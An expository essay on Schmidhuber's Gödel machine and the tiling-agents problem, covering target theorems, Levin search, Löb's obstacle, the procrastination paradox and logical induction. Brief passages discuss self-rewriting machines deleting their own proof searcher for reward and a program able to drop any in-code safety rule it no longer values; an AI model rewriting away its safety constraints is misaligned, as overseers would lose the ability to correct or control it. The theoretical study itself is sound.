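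Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the same text. Programs that print their own code use the same trick. One part stores a coded description of the rest, and the rest uses this description twice, decoding it once and copying it once. Schmidhuber points out that software can include such a program, so the machine can generate an axiom for any stretch of its own initial memory. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) bases a similar construction on the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that, for any computable operation on program texts, there is a program that performs the operation on its own text.

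A description of the initial memory soon goes out of date. The machine could try to work out its present memory by retracing every operation since the start, but that would be slow, and it could not derive the inputs it had received. It therefore has an instruction, state2theorem, that reads part of the memory and adds the result to the current proof as a theorem. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, and obtains the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction spends the 5,555 steps in between on a preliminary check and on reading the clock. The theorem needs no other proof, because the computation has already produced the result.

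The machine can misread its memory if the contents change while it is reading them. The pointer to the next instruction, for example, changes many times during the reading. A wrong value would enter the proof as a false theorem and might contradict other theorems. The preliminary check therefore establishes whether the bits could change during the reading. If they could, the instruction adds nothing to the proof.

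### The target theorem

The machine may run a switchprog only after it has proved the target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at step t₁, the machine hands control to the switchprog; otherwise it keeps running its current software. The rest of the memory, s(t₁), and the environment, Env(t₁), are the same in both cases. The theorem therefore states that the machine can expect more reward from t₁ onwards if it switches than if it does not. A proof only needs to establish which utility is larger, not how large either one is.

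The step t₁ lies in the future because it takes time to recognise a proof and act on it. A rewrite that would help at step 1,000,000 may be useless at step 1,000,500 if an opportunity has passed by then. The machine therefore proves the theorem for a definite later step, and an instruction called check handles the timing:

1. It tests whether the last line of the current proof has the form of a target theorem.
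2. It tests whether there is enough time left to set the switchbit before t₁. If there isn't, it stops and the search continues.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and hands control to the switchprog.

No other instruction can set the bit or start a switchprog. The machine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or reading its memory. Every line therefore follows from the axioms and the observations, so the machine does not need to check finished proofs separately.

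Both sides of the inequality use the utility function in force before the rewrite, and the left side depends on what the rewritten software would really do. Everitt and colleagues' term for this is a realistic valuation. When people ask whether the machine could adopt a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards, Schmidhuber answers that it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present function. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) similarly lets the machine change its axioms only if the old ones prove that the change is useful.

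Neither condition ensures that the original goal is sensible. If the highest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber mentions this case and calls such environments uninteresting.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem is meant to show that the machine does not settle for a mediocre improvement by accepting the first one it can prove. The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the formal system is consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving a target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another switchprog later.

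The proof depends on what happens if the switchbit stays at 0. The machine keeps running its current software, including the searcher, which goes on testing switchprogs and will run any later one for which it proves a target theorem. The utility of not switching therefore includes the benefits of all later rewrites, minus the reward the machine misses while it looks for them. If switching now has a higher utility, it is better than waiting for a later rewrite.

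Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step, and any rewrite takes 10 steps during which it earns nothing. Rewrite A would raise its earnings to 0.6 per step but erase the searcher. Switching to A would earn 990 × 0.6 = 594, compared with 500 for never rewriting anything. But suppose the searcher, if it kept running, would after 100 steps prove the target theorem for rewrite B, which raises earnings to 0.9 per step. Not switching to A would then earn 100 × 0.5 + 890 × 0.9 = 851. Since this is more than 594, the target theorem for A is false, and a machine that proves only true statements will not adopt A.

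A version of A that keeps the searcher does slightly better. The rewrite delays the search, and therefore B's arrival, by 10 steps, so the total is 100 × 0.6 + 880 × 0.9 = 852. This is more than 851, so the target theorem for this version is true.

Schmidhuber uses the same argument to answer the worry that a harmless first rewrite might open the way to destructive ones. The left side of the inequality covers everything the rewritten machine will do, including its own later rewrites, so the first proof must take them into account. In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience, he describes this as collapsing all levels of learning how to learn into one. The machine may even give up proofs altogether, since Schmidhuber (2007) notes in *2006* that rewrites that destroy the proof searcher can also be optimal in this sense.

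The reply correctly describes what the theorem requires, but it also shows how much the machine has to prove. To compare A with continued search, the machine needs information about what the searcher will find, and the quickest way to get that information for the next 100 steps may be to run the searcher for 100 steps. If the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the machine needs some justification for relying on those proofs to lead to good rewrites. Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs, makes such a justification hard to obtain.

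### Searching for a proof

AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a fixed length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short technique can produce a very long proof, for instance by applying the same inference to each of a million memory cells.

The order of testing comes from Levin's universal search. Each proof technique has a probability based on its length. In a language with 32 instructions, for example, a technique of n instructions has probability 32^−n. No technique is the beginning of another, so the probabilities sum to at most 1. The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique whose probability P is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P steps, then erases its temporary results. Only a technique that reaches a target theorem within its step limit can interrupt this routine.

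A technique of four instructions, for example, has probability 32^−4 = 2^−20, so the searcher first tries it in phase 20, for a single step. Its allowance doubles with each phase. If it needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem, it succeeds in phase 30, when the allowance rises from 512 steps to 1,024. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so all 30 phases together take fewer than 2^31 steps, or about two billion, not counting the time spent on erasing. A processor that performed a billion steps a second would finish them in about two seconds.

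A technique of four instructions is unlikely to prove much about a machine's entire future. One of 20 instructions has probability 2^−100. If it also needs 1,000 steps, it succeeds in phase 110, and the bound rises to 2^111 steps, which would take about 80 million years at 10^18 steps a second.

Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of growth. If some technique can prove theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant times f(k) steps. The constant is proportional to 1/P, so it is about a million for the shorter technique and 10^30 for the longer one. The designer chooses the initial distribution, and a different one would favour other techniques.

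Levin's original method needs a quick test for each candidate. A lifetime policy has no such test, because an agent would have to follow it for its whole life to see how much reward it yields. A proof can predict that reward far more quickly, and checking the proof takes little time.

If the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact, the next search can build on the earlier one using the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), Schmidhuber's extension of Levin's method. OOPS stores each successful technique so that later techniques can read, copy and call it but not overwrite it. It spends half of its time on techniques that begin with the latest successful one and half on new ones, which may also call the stored techniques. Techniques can also temporarily change the probabilities of their own continuations, so the system can learn to search better.

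Suppose proving a second target theorem from scratch requires a technique of probability 2^−40, but a technique that calls the first one as a subroutine has probability 2^−25. The expected search time then falls by a factor of about 32,000. If the stored techniques don't help, little time is lost. Schmidhuber calls a searcher n-bias-optimal if it finds any solution of probability P that takes t steps to produce and test within n × t/P steps. OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, so it is guaranteed to find the four-instruction technique within about 8.4 billion steps.

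### Optimal relative to what

The theorem shows that the switchprog is "globally optimal" only compared with what the current machine would otherwise do. If the machine passes up one rewrite, it will carry out the next one for which it finds a proof, whether or not that one is the best available. The comparison therefore leaves out any program the searcher would not reach within the machine's lifetime, even if it is far better. Schmidhuber acknowledges this when he describes the result as relative to the resource limits and the initial search strategy.

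A poor searcher makes the standard easier to meet. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose the searcher would need 900 steps instead of 100 to find rewrite B. Not switching is then worth 900 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.9 = 531. Rewrite A, which erases the searcher and is worth 594, now counts as globally optimal, which it didn't with the faster searcher. The machine still does better by adopting A than by not switching. But two machines with the same utility function and environment but different searchers can end up with very different programs, each optimal in the theorem's sense.

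The theorem also sets no minimum level of performance. A machine that never finds a proof never rewrites itself, so it satisfies the theorem trivially but performs only as well as its initial solver.

Schmidhuber also proposes a relaxed target theorem, with "at least as high as" in place of "higher than". The machine then accepts any rewrite that it can prove does no harm. This makes some proofs easier to find but lets the machine make pointless changes.

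### Consistency and soundness

The optimality theorem assumes a consistent formal system, and its proof also assumes that such a system proves only true target theorems. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, as shown by the earlier example in which the false axiom "F is inconsistent" is added to a consistent system F.

Suppose a Gödel machine uses this enlarged system and its lifetime has no limit. At step t₁ it must either take a reward of 1 or run a program that searches F for a contradiction and gives a reward of 10 when it finds one. The new axiom implies that the search will succeed. The machine therefore proves that running the program has a utility of 10 and refusing has a utility of 1, so it switches to the program and searches forever without receiving a reward. It never detects the error, because an unfinished search does not contradict the axiom at any step.

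Consistency is enough in some simple cases. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the lifetime is known, and the axioms give the exact probability of every outcome as a fraction, then a finite calculation gives both utilities. Any formal system with enough arithmetic can reproduce that calculation and prove the correct comparison, so a consistent one cannot also prove the opposite. In general, however, the theorem needs a sound system. Zhang and colleagues repeat the original gap in their 2026 restatement, where they write that consistency turns the proof into "a true utility comparison".

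A valid proof can still lead to a bad decision if an axiom about the world is false. If a robot's axioms include a battery life of ten hours but the battery lasts only one, the robot may prove that a long detour is worthwhile and then stop halfway. An observation may also contradict an axiom. If an input arrives that an axiom rules out, the machine can turn that input into a theorem, which makes the system inconsistent. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the target theorem for every switchprog, so the machine could justify any rewrite.

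Schmidhuber responds by stating predictions as probabilities below 1, so an unexpected input is improbable but need not contradict anything. He recommends treating the hardware the same way, since real computers make errors and a theorem about their behaviour is at best true with high probability. This avoids many contradictions, but a wrong probability can still lead the machine to a harmful rewrite.

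### Useful rewrites without a proof

Because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power may ignore rewrites that would help. A real machine also ignores rewrites that it cannot prove useful in time. Schmidhuber accepts both limits and answers that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, humans cannot do much either.

Requiring a proof before each rewrite fits the way mathematicians work better than the way engineers do. An engineer who has tried a new sorting routine on a million inputs will usually install it without a proof that it is better. A Gödel machine can act similarly, because the theorem it must prove is about expected utility. Its axioms may include a prior probability that the new routine is faster and a rule for updating that probability. Once tests have raised the probability from, say, 0.5 to 0.98, the machine can prove that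 installing the routine has the higher expected utility, even though it cannot prove that the routine is faster. Schmidhuber makes a similar point to people who ask whether formal proofs make sense in an uncertain world, noting that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards.

The conclusion then depends on the prior, as it does for AIXI. A machine whose axioms amount to a dogmatic prior could correctly prove that it should never try the better lever. Schmidhuber writes that the machine handles exploration in a principled way, since it experiments when it can prove that doing so raises expected utility. Bayes-optimal agents follow the same principle and can stop exploring too soon, so the machine may too.

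How hard a target theorem is to prove depends on the task, and Schmidhuber gives an example with an easy proof. The initial solver is AIXItl, which spends an enormous time on its set-up before it acts. An agent that keeps pressing a lever in this environment gets the highest possible reward at each step, and the axioms include this fact. A short proof then shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. The proof doesn't have to predict what the searcher would find later, because no later rewrite can earn more per step than pressing the lever, so waiting can only lose reward.

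Schmidhuber's other, more everyday example is an agent that wants to avoid hunger but has an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can make a small rewrite that sends it to the supermarket now and leaves the route, and all of tomorrow's plans, for later. Schmidhuber argues that limited changes like this are often easier to justify than complete ones, and here he uses the relaxed target theorem. The example shows why a machine might start with small rewrites, but he gives no proof for it. A real proof would need axioms about hunger, closing times and walking speed, and the agent would have to finish it early enough to reach the supermarket before it closes.

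He also doesn't see environments that no program can compute as a problem. Proofs are finite strings of symbols even when they concern uncountably many objects, as theorems about the real numbers do, so a machine might prove that a strategy is best without being able to compute the environment. He responds to objections based on general undecidability theorems by saying that the theorems concern infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events. That makes many questions decidable in principle, but deciding them may take longer than the machine's life.

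### What AIXItl fixes and a Gödel machine can change

Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005) treats AIXItl and HSEARCH as the methods most closely related to the Gödel machine. The table compares the Gödel machine with AIXItl.

| | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Which listed program it follows | All of its software |
| What stays fixed | Proof search and the routine that runs the programs | Hardware rules, clock and inputs |
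| What it must prove | A program never overestimates its value, after any history | Switching at t₁ is better than continuing |
| If it finds no proof | It has no program to run | The initial solver carries on |

The last row matters under Leike's Gödel prior, which keeps AIXItl's list of programs empty forever. A Gödel machine that never found a proof would at least keep acting. It also has less to prove in one respect, because its theorem concerns one decision at one time, whereas AIXItl needs a guarantee for every possible history. But AIXItl's guarantee covers every program within its limits that has a suitable proof, and the Gödel machine has no comparable guarantee.

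AIXItl's set-up time and computing time per cycle stay the same however long it runs. Theorists usually ignore such constants when they describe how computing time grows, but the constants matter if the utility function counts every step. A Gödel machine can reduce its own constants if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. Suppose it has 10^12 steps left, plans to spend half of them searching, and finds a rewrite that takes a million steps and doubles the speed of the search. The rewrite takes a millionth of the remaining time and lets the machine do nearly twice as much searching. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that such a change is worthwhile, whatever the exact utilities. But faster searching is valuable only if it leads to good rewrites, so this proof too requires some trust in the machine's later proofs.

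Until the machine finds its first proof, it relies on its initial searcher and is still slowed by the full factor of 1/P, a large constant. Schmidhuber suggests shortening some proofs by adding generally useful theorems as axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch, but leaves open which ones to choose. A single false axiom could make the system unsound.

A Gödel machine can also change its hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends the first 10 building faster hardware. If it receives no reward during those years, the new hardware has to raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth to make up for them. In the Serious Science lecture, he notes that no rewrite lets the machine compute what an ordinary computer cannot. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes a proof that a change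 raises utility from a proof that the agent can now solve a problem beyond its available resources.

This freedom also limits what designers can guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove, for their own version of the machine, that a program able to rewrite all its code can in principle turn itself into any other program. A safety rule in the code therefore lasts only as long as the program evaluates it as worth keeping, and the same applies to the axioms used in that evaluation. They conclude that an unconditional rule has to be enforced from outside, by hardware or an institution that the program cannot overwrite.

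### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation of the Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes his progress. Besides the solver and the searcher, his design has a scheduler that divides computing time between them, and the searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

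The Gödel machine was to run on Sleight, a system Steunebrink built for experiments with programs that inspect and change themselves. Sleight translates code written in the programming language Scheme and runs it on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. The running code can read and alter its own source, its variables and the record of which routines are in progress. It can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine, which therefore corresponds to the fixed hardware in the theory.

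A program that inspects itself must also control when it does so. Sleight splits all its work into tiny blocks and can be interrupted between any two consecutive blocks, which on a desktop computer of the time allowed about 50 million possible interruptions a second. By default, a process stops while another inspects it, so its memory does not change while it is being read. Steunebrink considered this part of the task solved.

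The proofs were not yet in place. He was still working on a description of how Sleight operates that a program running on Sleight could use, which corresponds to the hardware axioms. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also wondered how existing theorem provers would cope, since they would have to reason about running code that included the prover itself and had limited time and memory. He was not very optimistic that one could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait, and thought people might have to teach and test such systems as they grow.

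In more recent work on the proof requirement, Zhang and colleagues start from a program that has access to its own source code, simulates itself for a limited time and then changes itself. The program becomes a Gödel machine if it accepts a change only when the simulation contains a valid proof of the target theorem. They call two self-modifying systems equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and behave identically between rewrites. By this definition, every self-simulating program of this kind is equivalent to some Gödel machine, and vice versa.

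A running program can also replace the part of itself that carries out replacements. It first stores the new version as data, then redirects control to it, and finally overwrites the old version, which is no longer running. The program can inspect and modify itself at every stage. The construction is mathematical, and it still requires the computation that the original proof search required.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classifies the Gödel machine's proof requirement as a "proof-carrying gate". According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have replaced this requirement with statistical approximations. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites coding agents, shares the name but uses benchmark scores to evaluate its changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate of improvement instead of a proof.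 *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also requires a certificate for each change, but keeps the underlying language model fixed and lets the agent modify only a small adapter and the software around the model.

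## Proving that a successor's proofs can be trusted

A Gödel machine that keeps its proof searcher after a rewrite will base its later rewrites on proofs that nobody has found yet. In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated the problem of trusting such proofs in advance. Their agent acts only when it has proved that an action serves its goal, and it tries to build a successor that follows the same rule.

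An agent can't predict everything a more capable successor will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess program could play as well as the program. The agent therefore has to approve the successor on the general grounds that it will act only on proofs and that what it proves will be true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning about future versions of oneself Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list it with decision theory and logical uncertainty among the problems of designing highly reliable agents. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it approves successors like itself, which approve further successors like themselves. The difficulty is proving that whatever the successor proves will be true.

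### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "the system proves φ". If a system is sound, then □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, φ is true") holds for every statement φ. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system itself can rarely prove this. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the theorem for Peano arithmetic:

if PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ.

The same holds for stronger systems such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A system can therefore prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true" only if it already proves φ. If φ is false, a sound system cannot prove this implication.

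Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". One can also go the other way and derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

1. Suppose a system S proves □φ → φ. Let S′ be S with the extra axiom "not φ".
2. S′ proves that S does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
3. If S′ were inconsistent, "not φ" would lead to a contradiction in S, so S would prove φ. S′ can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
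4. By Gödel's second theorem, S′ is inconsistent. Hence S proves φ.

Löb's theorem extends beyond arithmetic to any notion of proof, knowledge or belief that meets three conditions, provided the language allows self-referential sentences. The agent must believe whatever is provable, believe B if it believes both A and "if A then B", and believe that it believes A whenever it believes A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

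### Where the agent's argument fails

Fallenstein and Soares work with an agent with two parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A suggester, which may be clever but isn't fully trusted, can propose another action together with a proof, in some theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

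Now suppose the proposed action is to switch to a successor of the same design, which uses a theory T′. T already proves that the successor's fallback policy would be at least as good as the present default. The agent still has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback policy, and would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's code ensures that it either takes its fallback action or takes an action a with a valid proof in T′.
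2. If it takes the fallback action, there is nothing more to show.
3. Otherwise, T′ proves that a is at least as good as the fallback action.
4. Therefore a is at least as good as the fallback action.

The last step requires "if T′ proves it, it is true" for every such comparison, because the agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem the agent can take this step in T only if T already proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback action, after every observation. For a car whose fallback is to brake, T would have to prove that driving into a wall is no worse than braking. A sound theory doesn't prove this, so the agent can't justify the rewrite, however harmless it is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

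A second agent is easier to trust if it only reasons and doesn't act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act once it has proved a sentence A, and an assistant that looks for the proof. When the assistant reports success, the machine can infer that A is provable, but it can't infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it can already infer that the check will succeed. One remedy is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable.

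This remedy doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove "A(n) is provable for every n" without being able to prove "A(n) is true for every n". Weaver shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can always make this second inference. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that every A(n) is provable. If n codes no such proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n does code one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But proving "A(n) is true for every n" would amount to proving the system's own consistency.

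### Trust that runs out

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axioms required for the fourth step of the argument.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times. After that it uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting with a higher theory only delays this. An agent that started with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would reach T₀ in less than twelve days. Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, which is an odd restriction on an agent that is supposed to be improving.

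### The procrastination paradox

One can write a theory that includes the missing axiom and declares its own proofs correct, but by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of how an agent using such a theory could go wrong without ever noticing a contradiction.

The agent's goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It assumes its proofs are correct, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, and it waits. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

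An agent that uses ZFC can't assume that its later proofs are correct. It therefore has no proof that waiting is safe, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what protects ZFC from the paradox, and that a good repair must remove the first without bringing back the second. (The simple version of the paradox requires an agent that is indifferent to delay. With discounting, pressing the button later is worth less than pressing it now.)

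### Endless chains and unspecified levels

In 2013 Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory, Tₙ, proves that the next, Tₙ₊₁, is right about a restricted class of statements. An agent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, so the rewrites can continue indefinitely.

The class consists of statements that something holds for all numbers, where a computation can check each case. "The agent never destroys the world" belongs to it if the environment is computable, because a computation can check each time step. "The button gets pressed at some time" doesn't, because no finite wait can refute it. Some restriction like this is necessary. If each theory could prove that everything the next one proves is true, every agent in the chain could leave the button to its successor. Each theory would then have proved the false statement that the button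 gets pressed, so none of them would be sound.

Comparisons of discounted utility can fit the restriction, even though they concern an infinite future. Suppose the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a proposed action has earned a weighted total of 0.7 after three steps. The remaining steps together carry a weight of 0.125, so its final total can't exceed 0.825. If the fallback policy earns 0.85 within some finite time, a finite calculation refutes the claim that the proposed action is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares use this property to let their agents approve an unlimited series of rewrites, provided utilities and discount weights are computable.

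Parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe, lets every generation use the same system. It replaces the level numbers of the finite chain with an unspecified whole number κ, which may be 0. Under the trust axiom, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose each agent must prove that its action leads to no accident for the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove; otherwise, the agent checks that the present step is safe. Its successor will also act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and the axiom lets the agent infer from this that the successor will actually be safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the present step, this gives the required κ steps of safety. The agent can therefore approve a successor that has the same system and the same rule.

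This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the system can't prove that κ is greater than 0, and the axiom guarantees nothing when κ is 0. The system's theorems are all true if κ is 0, which makes the axiom, and therefore the theorems, true if κ is 1, and so on for every value. Someone outside the system can conclude that no accident will ever happen, although the agents only reason about κ steps. Like Fallenstein's chain, this method suits goals of avoiding something, but a requirement that covers only the next κ steps can't force an agent to press a button that has no deadline.

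Weaver finds such constructions clever but "nonstandard", and thinks this is probably unavoidable. He replaces truth with assertibility, a formal version of having a perfect justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no axiom for inferring A from its assertibility. A system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible without contradicting Löb's theorem, and the machine may act on assertible statements as if it had proved them. This handles the assistant and both gaps described above.

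A successor that acts on its own still requires a sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 larger than the next. The i-th agent must show that its action makes the success of its goal assertible κᵢ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"). Weaver proves, for the basic system, that if the underlying axioms are sound, no false sentence of arithmetic becomes provably assertible at any finite level. Consistency is not enough, because consistent axioms can include the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, and the machine can then prove that "0 = 1" is assertible.

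### Probabilities instead of proofs

Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried to avoid the obstacle with an agent that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle requires that if the agent's probability for a statement φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

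The missing precision prevents a liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "the agent's probability for L is below 0.5". If that probability were 0.3, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5, and so would be certain of L. If it were 0.7, the agent would be certain that L was false. At exactly 0.5, the agent knows only that the probability is extremely close to 0.5, so it can remain unsure whether it is below 0.5. Reflective oracles avoid the same paradox by answering at random. But Fallenstein later showed that the probabilistic system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems that use proofs.

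*Logical induction* is a computable way to assign such probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

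Suppose the price of "the n-th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for large n. A trader could keep selling these shares and make about 10 cents on each, since roughly one such statement in ten is true. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. Similarly, if a statement's price kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so the price of every statement converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover.

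A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. In an example from *Logical Induction* (2016), if the inductor supposes that it will later consider a sentence φ more than 95 per cent likely, it gives φ a probability of at least 0.95, even if it now thinks φ improbable. Paradoxical sentences limit this trust slightly. For a sentence stating that its own future probability will be below 0.5, the inductor gives a very low probability if it supposes that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it supposes that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

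This is the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof system. It holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long an agent must wait before relying on it. It also concerns an inductor's beliefs about a definite later day, whereas an agent that wants to build a successor must judge what a different program will believe and do. LessWrong's list of work on tiling agents includes a 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

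*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers another possibility, an estimator that revises its estimates in response to informal arguments. If it learned that a good argument for a claim exists, it could change its estimate without seeing the argument. The paper finds no sign that Löb's theorem rules this out, but it has no estimator to test the idea on.

### Proofs of limited length

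A real agent can only examine proofs up to some length. If the limit is fixed, Löb's theorem doesn't rule out trust. Suppose a successor considers only proofs of at most 100 characters. For any φ, true or false, its predecessor's system can prove "if φ has a proof of at most 100 characters, φ is true". If there is such a proof, the system proves φ. If there isn't, the system can prove this by checking every string up to that length. But with 50 different characters there are nearly 10^170 strings, so a predecessor that relied on this method would need far longer proofs than its successor is allowed to use.

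A short, general argument that worked for every limit would avoid the enumeration. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that Löb's theorem has a counterpart for such arguments. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then

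if the system proves "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", there is a number K such that it proves "p(k) for all k > K".

So if an agent has a single argument for trusting proofs of p(k) at every length limit, it can already prove p(k) for all large k. Even with proof lengths limited, the agent must either do a huge case-by-case check or face the original obstacle.

The same theorem can help agents cooperate. Critch considers a one-off prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. For large enough k, two FairBots cooperate. The system can prove that if there is a short proof that they cooperate, they will find it and cooperate, and the bounded theorem turns this into a proof that they do. This is surprising because the two programs seem bound to wait for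 each other until their searches fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem is useful when finding a proof of a statement makes the statement true. Proving that a successor is safe does not make it safe, and proving that the button will get pressed makes the agent less likely to press it.

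*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this theory of bounded programs in the proof-checking language Lean. It is less clear how large k must be. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of p may have to be than the proof of □p → p, and asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants. With such a bound, one could calculate a sufficient k rather than know only that one exists.

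### How far the obstacle binds a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber responds to worries about later rewrites by arguing that the first proof already covers them. Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as the type of agent they study, with a fallback policy of remaining a Gödel machine. The machine may then have to reason about its future proofs on both sides of the target theorem, and they find a difficulty on each side.

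If a self-improving machine switches to a program that also acts on proofs in the same theory, it has to show that those proofs will lead to good rewrites, which is the Löbian obstacle. If it doesn't switch, its current proof searcher keeps running. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, and if they were inconsistent, the searcher could prove the target theorem for any program, which might by luck be an excellent one. The machine therefore can't rule out that continuing would go very well, and Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than continuing.

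This conclusion is too strong, because the machine can sometimes calculate, without trusting any proofs, an upper bound on the value of continuing. In Schmidhuber's lever example, suppose each press earns the maximum reward of 1, the machine has 1,000 steps left, and switching takes 5 steps. If its current software is certain to earn nothing for at least 10 more steps, switching is worth 995 and continuing is worth at most 990, however good the later rewrites are.

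For a more modest rewrite, the limit is too high to help. Rewrite A in the earlier example was worth 594. If any other rewrite takes 10 steps and rewards can't exceed 1, this kind of bound only limits the value of continuing to 990, which doesn't prove that A is better. With a finite life and finitely many possible inputs, the machine could in principle simulate its own search instead. But it would have to repeat the simulation for every possible series of inputs, and the opportunity to make the rewrite could be gone by the time it had a proof.

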